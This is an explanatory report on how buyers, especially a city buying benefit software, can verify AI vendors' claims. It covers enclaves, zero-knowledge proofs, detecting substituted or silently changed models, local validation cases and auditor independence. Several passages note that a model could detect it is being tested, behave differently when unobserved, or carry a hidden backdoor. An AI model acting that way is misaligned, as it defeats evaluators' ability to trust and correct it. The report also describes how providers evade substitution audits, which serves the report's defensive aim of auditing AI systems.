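Two techniques could let a vendor prove something about a model without showing the assessor the model itself. The first uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The vendor loads its encrypted model, and the assessor loads encrypted test cases and a scoring program that both sides have approved. The processor runs the test, releases only the agreed results, and signs a record, called a hardware attestation, that identifies the program and the model file. Unlike the attestations that vendors sign in purchasing, this one comes from the machine that ran the test.

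A valid record shows that a specific model file produced the recorded results on specific cases, so the vendor can't have swapped in another model or edited the answers. The assessor's questions also stay secret, so they can't leak into the next model's training data. But everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. The pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenMined used enclaves on Nvidia H100 processors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that such tests have so far involved only small systems that were not in production.

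The second technique, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of trust in the manufacturer. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the vendor to one set of weights without disclosing them. The vendor then runs the assessor's cases and produces a proof that the answers came from those weights, which the assessor can check without seeing the model. A vendor that used different weights or changed an answer would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed.

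In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues mention several proof-based methods that researchers have built, including proofs that a vendor trained a decision tree (a simple kind of model) fairly, audits that reveal neither the model nor the data, and certificates of fairness for the cases a live system receives. They warn that these methods need the vendor's active cooperation and may take much more computing.

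The work falls mainly on the vendor, which has to produce the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that proving a model was trained correctly takes considerably more work than the training itself. That may be practical for a small credit-scoring model, but much less so for a large language model. Enclaves usually need far less extra computing because the processor runs the model normally, though someone still has to build and secure the setup. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves hardware attestation for AAL-4, which it estimates would cost millions of dollars a year, but a single test in an enclave would be a much smaller job.

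Neither technique corrects a badly designed test. If the vendor chose 300 easy applications, even a flawless proof would show only that the model did well on those 300 easy applications. A model could still detect that it was being tested, and a backdoor would stay hidden. Proofs of how the model was trained might catch some backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these proofs would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Such proofs work best when the buyer specifies the training method, but most AI buyers leave that choice to the vendor, whose expertise they are paying for.

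### Which claims need which access

The table sets out the least access that would allow a meaningful check of some common claims.

| Vendor's claim | Access needed | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "It gets 90% of applications like yours right." | Black-box, with the buyer's own unpublished cases | Whether the vendor or the model treated the test differently |
| "An applicant's nationality doesn't affect the decision." | Black-box for paired tests; white-box for stronger evidence | Whether other details, such as a surname, stand in for nationality |
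| "The reasons it gives are its real reasons." | White-box | How far to trust current methods of interpreting models |
| "It had never seen the benchmark questions." | Outside-the-box: the training data | Whether the data included reworded versions |
| "It behaves the same when nobody is testing it." | White-box, plus records of live use | How much any awareness of tests changes its behavior |
| "It is safe even if the filters fail." | Grey-box, with the filters off | Failures that the assessor didn't think to look for |
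| "We removed its dangerous abilities." | White-box, including further training | Whether a more skilled team could bring them back |
| "We follow our own safety policy." | Outside-the-box: records and staff interviews | Anything the company deliberately hides |
| "These results came from this model." | A secure enclave, a zero-knowledge proof or a supervised rerun | Whether the test was any good |
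| "There is no backdoor." | White-box and full training records, which can only reduce the doubt | Whether someone hid one too well to find |

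## Whether test results hold for the system delivered and the place it is used

Suppose the city tests its benefit software in March, measures 90% accuracy and signs the contract. By September, staff may be using a different model under the same product name, or the same model with new instructions. Even if the vendor has changed nothing, applicants may have started sending in a new form that the software reads badly. The March figure was correct, but the city can no longer rely on it to know how often the software is right.

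### Why the model behind a product can change

Many AI products use a model that another company runs. They send it each request over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The request names a model, but nothing in the returned text proves which model produced it.

A provider can save money through model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one it named, or an altered version of that model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who pays for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and gets one with 70 billion. A provider can also quantize the model, storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. Quantization often does little harm, and some engineers would consider it routine maintenance. But if the assessor tested the original model, the results may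 not apply to the quantized one.

The worst cases come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models without the developers' permission, and examined three of them closely. Eleven of the 24 endpoints tested (an endpoint is one provider's interface to one model) failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface, but only about 37% through the resellers. The identity checks are probabilistic, and low accuracy alone doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model. A city is unlikely to buy from an anonymous reseller, but a small vendor that supplies the city might be tempted to. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also reports downgraded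 models and pricing discrepancies among ten commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to many models.

Systems also change by accident. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody identified them for weeks. A customer who had tested the model in July would have had no reason to doubt that the results still held.

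### Comparing an interface with the original model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so an auditor can run the original model and compare its answers with those from a commercial endpoint. Language models generate text partly at random, so the answers won't match word for word. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares whole collections of answers.

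The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The difference between the two sources is

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are two answers from the original, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, k is the number of matching positions, and E means the average over all such pairs. If the endpoint serves the original model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose that two answers from the original match at 15 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 17, and one from each match at only 12. D is then 15 + 17 − 24 = 8.

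To check whether chance could explain a D of 8, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two random piles and recalculate D. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a D of 8 or more, the auditor can conclude that the endpoint differs from the original. In simulations where the researchers altered models in known ways, the test typically detected the alteration about 77% of the time.

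Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models that nine companies were selling in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

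A different model isn't necessarily a worse one. On a set of programming problems, D correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy. Gao and colleagues also couldn't tell from the outside why an endpoint differed. An assessment of "Llama 3.1" may not apply to the Llama 3.1 that a particular company sells, so the city should test through the same provider that the finished product will use.

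The comparison with published weights doesn't work for models such as GPT or Claude, whose developers keep the weights secret. An assessor can still save a few hundred answers on the day of the test and later check whether new answers come from the same distribution. That would reveal a change since the assessment, but not whether the provider was serving the right model during the assessment.

### Partial substitution and what auditors still miss

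A provider that wants to save money without getting caught can use a cheaper model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that the equality test did no better than chance when a quantized version wrote just 20% of them. Other methods were weaker still. Software trained to recognize models by their writing style was right about half the time when distinguishing a quantized model from the original, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name didn't help, since a provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

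A successor, the rank-based uniformity test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with the original model, scores them along with the endpoint's answer, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Too many answers near the top or bottom suggest that the endpoint is running a different model.

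Both tests have trouble with honest providers, which run the same model in different ways. Providers choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are), penalize repetition to different degrees and add their own default instructions. An auditor who treats every difference as cheating will accuse innocent companies. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted both tests to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, the adjusted tests never detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had to adapt the older tests for the comparison, so the detection rate of zero may understate how well those tests can work. But making a test more tolerant of honest differences does make it easier to cheat.

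Their own method looks for individual answers that the named model would have been unlikely to write. It gives each answer the score

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor scores the surprise of each answer by adding up how improbable each word was under the original model. Before counting the high-scoring answers, the auditor adjusts the temperature used in the calculation until the scores balance around zero, which removes differences that affect all the answers alike. In one experiment, the auditor flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of its 200 answers scored above 3. A provider that replaces 10% of its answers supplies about 20 from the other model, so the method detects the replacement if enough of those 20 score above 3.

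The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 7% of simulated audits. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the method caught at most 7% of cases involving long answers, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. Auditors may therefore have the most trouble detecting one of the most tempting substitutions, in which a provider keeps using the previous release. The method also requires the original weights, so it can't check the many commercial products whose model weights are secret.

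Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider. They saw more promise in secure enclaves, and found that running a small model in one reduced its output by less than 3% under heavy use. That reduction is small, but the provider has to agree to use an enclave.

### Catching silent changes after the test

An assessor who only wants to know whether anything has changed since the assessment can use much cheaper methods. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints a single letter, "x", every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages indicates a change in the system. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the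 price of GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the equality test.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new graphics card, so some of the changes may have been harmless. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

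Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that does not need the probabilities. They look for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first words. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one word more likely, and then only that word appears. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. A public log confirmed that one of them occurred because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then cannot see the first word.

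The city could ask its vendor to run a check like this on the underlying model and send the alerts to city staff. Staff would then know when to test whether the software had become worse at judging benefit applications, which an alert alone wouldn't show.

### The same model with different instructions and tools

A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, and that the model's weights and the API had not changed. One change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic found that this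 instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt code quality, and removed it on April 20.

A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong at any point. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, even though the company had access to the whole system. A city with a trial account would probably have missed them too, unless it had saved test cases from its own work and rerun them.

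OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) uses the term "harness" for everything that surrounds a model during a task, including the instructions, the tools, the memory of earlier steps, and the rules for retrying after a mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available to the model. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget in a similar exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI therefore recommends describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

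The guidance asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: what a system can do with the best available setup, how it compares with others under the same setup, or how well its safeguards resist a capable attacker. A buyer usually wants to know instead how the product performs with the setup in the contract. If the vendor's test allowed $2 of computing and five attempts per application, but the contract price covers only 20 cents and one attempt, the vendor's accuracy figure could be honest and still be higher than the accuracy the city would get.

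Developers have an incentive to choose a harness that favors their system. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a dispute over one of OpenAI's benchmark results and quotes two Stanford researchers who use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version, the setup and the run. If that is right, a buyer should ignore a two-point lead in a brochure unless the vendor ran both products under the same conditions.

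OpenAI's list of what an evaluation report should record therefore includes the reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, number of attempts and cost, as well as the version number.

### The same software in a different hospital

Even if a vendor delivers exactly the system it tested, the system can perform worse for the buyer because the buyer's cases are different. A well-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, provided the model to hundreds of US hospitals and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

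In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this claim at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with whether each patient developed sepsis, which happened in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

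Some results change from one hospital to another even if the model is equally good at both. The share of alerts that are correct is

s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, c is the share of patients without sepsis who correctly trigger no alert, and p is the share of patients who have sepsis. In Michigan, s was 0.33, c was 0.83 and p was 0.07, which gives about 12%. At a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and the same c would make fewer than 4% of alerts correct. Nurses there would answer about 26 alerts for each real case, instead of eight.

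Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital first. But if every hospital has to tune the model, a new customer can't use Epic's published figures to predict how well it will work. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore don't describe the current version. Training on local data also makes each hospital's model slightly different, so a test at one hospital is less informative about the model at another.

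Kamran and colleagues at Michigan later found another weakness in the original version, reported in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they excluded predictions made after doctors already suspected sepsis, the remaining ones were about as good as guessing. An assessor who included the later predictions would have credited the model with information that came from the doctors.

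A buyer's own equipment can also invalidate a test. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI tool on three years of records from a regional screening program in Britain. At the threshold set in advance, the tool would have called back 48% of the women for further tests, while the program called back 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local images lowered the tool's rate to 13%.

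Then the researchers noticed that the AI tool's recall rate had roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The upgrade had changed the images slightly, and the tool gave the new ones higher scores. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the tool would have recalled 91% of the women whose cancer the screening program had found. A contract that required the AI vendor to report its own changes would not have covered this upgrade, because the vendor had changed nothing.

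A hospital could have caught the problem by watching the recall rate, without waiting to learn which women had cancer. This is a practical reason for the recurring local validation that health researchers recommend. The city can similarly track the share of applications its software marks eligible. It processes 200,000 applications a year, or about 3,850 a week. If the software normally marks half of them eligible, chance alone would usually move the weekly figure by no more than 1.6 percentage points. A jump from 50% to 54% would need an explanation, although the cause might be a factory closure that changed who was applying rather than the software.

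### The people and procedures around the software

The results of an AI system also depend on what staff do before and after it runs. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined this by auditing Barcelona Activa, a public agency that finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search a database with TalentClue, a commercial platform. The audit followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, from September 2017 to September 2022, through seven stages that began with the employer's request and ended with the delivery of a shortlist.

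Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes, so an assessor who checked only the overall results would have found no problem. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's chance of making the shortlist was 0.786 times men's. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio was 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55 and 0.295 for non-binary candidates, although there were only 285 non-binary candidates. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Testing the search software on the people in its database would not have revealed their absence.

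The audit couldn't establish how much of this came from the software. Barcelona Activa didn't know how TalentClue ranked candidates, and its analysts kept no record of the search terms they chose or their reasons for rejecting anyone. The data also lacked the candidates' skills and experience, which might explain some of the gaps. But the audit does show why passing a test can't guarantee that a search tool will produce fair shortlists. Two agencies could use identical software and get different results because one tells its analysts to search for "recent graduate."

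The gap between men and women in shortlisting also narrowed over time, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An assessor who examined only the first year would have found a much larger gap than one who examined only the last.

If a product works badly for some groups, the buyer may hope to correct its outputs without the vendor's help. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of doing this with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They studied early warning systems, which colleges buy to identify students who may drop out so that advisors can contact them. The researchers built their own model and treated it as a vendor's product, adjusting its predictions without looking inside it or retraining it.

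The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of the adjustments used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, so they favored groups that were already doing well. Small, marginalized groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the numbers on the college's dashboard converge while the students who need help still don't get it.

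Part of the problem is arithmetic. If two groups have different shares of struggling students, flagging the same share of each group leads to different errors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 students are struggling in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another. If the college flags 200 students in each, it will miss at least 100 struggling students in the first group and flag at least 50 who are doing fine in the second, even if its predictions are perfect.

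The study covers one college and a research model, so a commercial product might respond better. It still suggests that a buyer should test the system on each group before signing, rather than count on repairing an unfair system later.

### Which changes should end an assessment

TAIRC, a group that researches AI evaluation, warns in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that a file of test results "can become misleading without containing a single false statement." It recommends that the contract define what counts as a material change, such as a new model version, revised instructions, an altered safety filter, a new source of documents, or a new subcontractor.

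A full retest after every such change would be expensive. Checking 300 applications by hand takes the city's caseworkers 150 hours, and some vendors update their products every week. What is retested should depend on which results the change could have affected.

| Change | Results in doubt | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new, different or quantized model | All results about the system's behavior | Full retest on new cases |
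| New instructions, reasoning setting, tools or document sources | Accuracy and consistency | Rerun saved cases; full retest if the answers shift |
| A new or weaker safety filter | Resistance to misuse; how often it blocks legitimate requests | Repeat those tests |
| A new threshold for the same scores | Both error rates, but not the AUC | Recalculate from the saved scores |
| New forms, scanners or record systems at the buyer | Accuracy on the affected inputs | Test cases from the new source |
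| A new group of users or a new purpose | Everything about that group or purpose | New sample, and a new review of possible harms |
| New staff procedures | Effects on people, but not the software's own accuracy | Compare outcomes at each stage |

The buyer causes several of these changes, so the vendor's promises can't cover all of them. When the benefits office redesigns its form, someone at the city has to tell whoever manages the AI contract.

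An expiry date is simpler than a list of changes but less reliable. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once during an annual certificate, and a 19% chance in any quarter. These figures are rough because the rate varied widely between providers and some of the changes may have been trivial. A date is still useful, since applicants and staff habits change gradually and unannounced. But the assessment should expire on that date or at the first material change, whichever comes first.

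### Version records, notice and retests

To know whether a system has changed, the buyer needs a record of what it tested. TAIRC recommends a dated configuration record that ties the vendor's general documents to the exact service under evaluation. The city's record would list the provider, model, version, instructions, reasoning setting, tools, document sources, filters and thresholds. It should also note which scanners and forms produced the test cases, since the mammography study shows how much they can matter. If the vendor considers its instructions secret, it can give the city a digital fingerprint of the text, which changes if the vendor edits even one character.

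The contract should then require the vendor to use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and to give notice before changing anything listed in the record. Notice given after a change comes too late to prevent wrong decisions. GSA's clause, for example, allows a contractor seven days to give notice after it identifies a harmful change. Thirty days' advance notice would give the city time to run the old and new versions side by side. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the vendor should be able to install it at once and report it the same day.

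A vendor can't give notice of a change that its own supplier has hidden, and several of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted wouldn't discuss their changes. The city therefore needs its own way to detect them. It could keep 100 old applications and run them through the software every week. If a change alters 3% of the software's answers, the chance that at least one of the 100 comes out differently is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. AI systems sometimes vary their answers even when nothing has changed, so the city should first run the set several times to learn how many differences are normal. This variation may make a small change harder to spot.

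The city can use these 100 cases to detect that the software has changed, but not to measure how accurate it is now. To measure accuracy after detecting a change, the city needs new cases that the vendor hasn't seen.

Even if the contract lets the city return to the old version during a retest, the vendor may not be able to restore it because its supplier has retired the model. Caseworkers would then have to process the affected applications by hand, so the city should keep enough trained staff to do it.

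## Whether an assessor paid by the seller can be independent

A buyer that can't test a system itself has to trust whoever did, often an assessor that the vendor chose and paid. Vendors prefer to rehire assessors that gave them favorable reports, so an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from one vendor and expects to keep it as a client for five years. Failing the vendor's product would probably cost the assessor $100,000 in profit. If it passes a bad product and is later exposed, it loses $500,000 of business from other clients. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of a false report is only $25,000. An honest report would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeded 20%.

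The assessor can be lenient without falsifying anything, by interpreting borderline results in the seller's favor or leaving an awkward finding out of the summary.

Vendors also control access to their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that assessors need AI developers' cooperation to examine future models, and may avoid findings that would jeopardize it. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer could therefore lose access by criticizing it.

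### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the assessor comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. The plant hires and pays the auditor.

The state's pollution regulator had strict rules on paper. It recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost around $800 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

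Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

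- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges make unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid more for accuracy: about $1,050 per audit to the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges', and $700 to those furthest off.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the control plants. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found only 56% within them. Many auditors had apparently chosen numbers that would pass without looking too good. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

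The four changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the drop came only from the scheme attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less than the control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few control plants. Capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest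 penalties.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee, for example, does little good if the plant can bribe the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

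The auditors in the reformed group were still paid, and more than before, so payment is compatible with honest reporting, at least when the audited company doesn't choose the auditor or control the fee, and somebody checks the work. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. The experiment doesn't refute this, because random assignment also made it harder for auditors and plants to become close.

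### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI assessments is that the Gujarat auditors knew what to measure. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and two teams could use the same equipment at the same outlet and compare their numbers. AI assessors often have to invent the test. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what "good" means.

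A vendor that helps write the standard for an assessment can influence the result without anyone misreporting a number. Suppose a vendor persuades the assessor to test its benefit software only on typed applications. A second assessor who repeats the test will get the same score, and neither will learn how the software handles handwriting. Random assignment and rechecks would therefore have to be combined with a standard that the vendor didn't write.

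Once the buyer has settled the test, rechecking AI can be easier than rechecking a factory. Pollution changes from day to day, but an assessor can save the city's 300 applications and the software's answers. If the first assessor wrongly marked 10 answers as correct, a second assessor who rechecked a random 60 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. At half an hour per application, this would take 30 hours. The recheck wouldn't reveal whether the vendor had given the first assessor a special version, so the second assessor should also run some new cases.

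The Gujarat regulator also punished violations. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. By contrast, an honest report on an AI product may change little if the buyer has already signed a contract it can't leave.

### The test of Evolv's weapons scanners

In Gujarat, the auditors' reports contained false numbers. A US school security case shows that a vendor can also benefit from a test that finds real faults if the published version omits them.

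Evolv Technologies sells Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that it advertises as using AI to tell weapons from harmless items such as keys. In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 said its reports were meant to help venues decide what to buy, according to *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, an investigation by IPVM, a company that researches security technology.

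NCS4's March 2022 report gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, and Evolv promoted the report as validation by a "fully independent third party." The published report had 25 pages, but NBC 5 Chicago reports that a private version had 52, and that IPVM obtained it when someone mistakenly released it in response to a public records request. The private version showed that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns. It detected only 58% of knives by NBC's account, or 53% by IPVM's.

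IPVM also obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and other documents. A draft contract names Evolv as the sponsor of the test, at a fixed price that two unnamed sources estimated at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, each with a list price of $10,000. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. The report went through at least 14 drafts. The public version no longer included the knife results or the evaluators' recommendation that Evolv be open about them.

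The criteria helped produce the high score. They covered details such as whether the LED lights worked, and IPVM found that they gave such features far more weight than detecting weapons. A product that scores 3 on 18 minor criteria and 1 on the two most important ones still averages 2.8.

Both organizations dispute IPVM's account. NCS4 said it had kept control of the document and hadn't edited individual ratings. It also said its reports are observations of a demonstration, not research or validation. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores and had withheld details that could help someone get past a scanner. That risk is a reasonable argument for not publishing a list of knives the scanner misses, but it doesn't justify hiding who paid for the test. The emails show that the day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score. NCS4 left that score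 in, although it had changed another low score to "N/A."

It is unclear how many schools relied on the report, and the public record doesn't identify any that bought scanners because of it. Evolv promoted the report to customers and investors, and said prospective customers could read the private version if they signed a confidentiality agreement. A school could have learned about the knives from the private version but not from the public one.

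In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Evolv. The FTC said that more than 800 schools in 40 states had the company's scanners by then. Most of the allegations concerned performance. In October 2022, for example, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials responded by making the system more sensitive, which reportedly led to a false alarm rate of 50%.

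*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes a separate FTC charge that Evolv called the NCS4 test fully independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design it, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report, and had sponsored the luncheons. Ferguson's summary doesn't mention a payment for the test itself, so the evidence for that payment comes from what IPVM obtained.

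Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on December 5. It bars Evolv from making misleading claims about its products or about test results. It also requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for its claims, but that evidence doesn't have to come from an independent tester.

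Schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel, but no refund of past payments. The order excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, had added more after using the first ones for over 45 days, or had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The FTC may have reasoned that these customers had seen enough of the product to judge it. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that some schools kept their scanners.

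The FTC acted more than two and a half years after the report came out, and its order doesn't apply to NCS4. Assigning the tester at random would have removed NCS4's financial reason to please Evolv, but the test had already revealed the problem with knives. Schools would have been better protected if someone other than Evolv had set the criteria and decided what to publish.

### Who should choose, pay and check

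*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. It considers payment by insurers or regulators especially promising but doesn't recommend a model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that would do the auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research, so those contributors have an interest in how audits are paid for.

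Insurers have a reason to want accurate assessments, but they can't decide what to charge until they have them. According to a commentary in Fortune, insurers currently have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. They are therefore more likely to pay for audits of ordinary products, where past claims give them some idea of the cost of failure, than to initiate the auditing of frontier models.

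*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It estimates that if each developer contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the fund would receive between $10 million and $50 million per company. Even $10 million would pay for about ten audits at AAL-2, the second of the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

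Under this plan, no single company could dismiss an assessor that criticized it. The companies might still have influence as a group, since Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set up the fund and provide its first money. They would have an independent nonprofit run the fund. That nonprofit would also need income that the companies couldn't withdraw after a run of bad reports.

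In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment, and the federation says the clearinghouse would assign auditors in a way that maximizes their independence from the industry. But because joining would be optional, the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or their customers required them to join.

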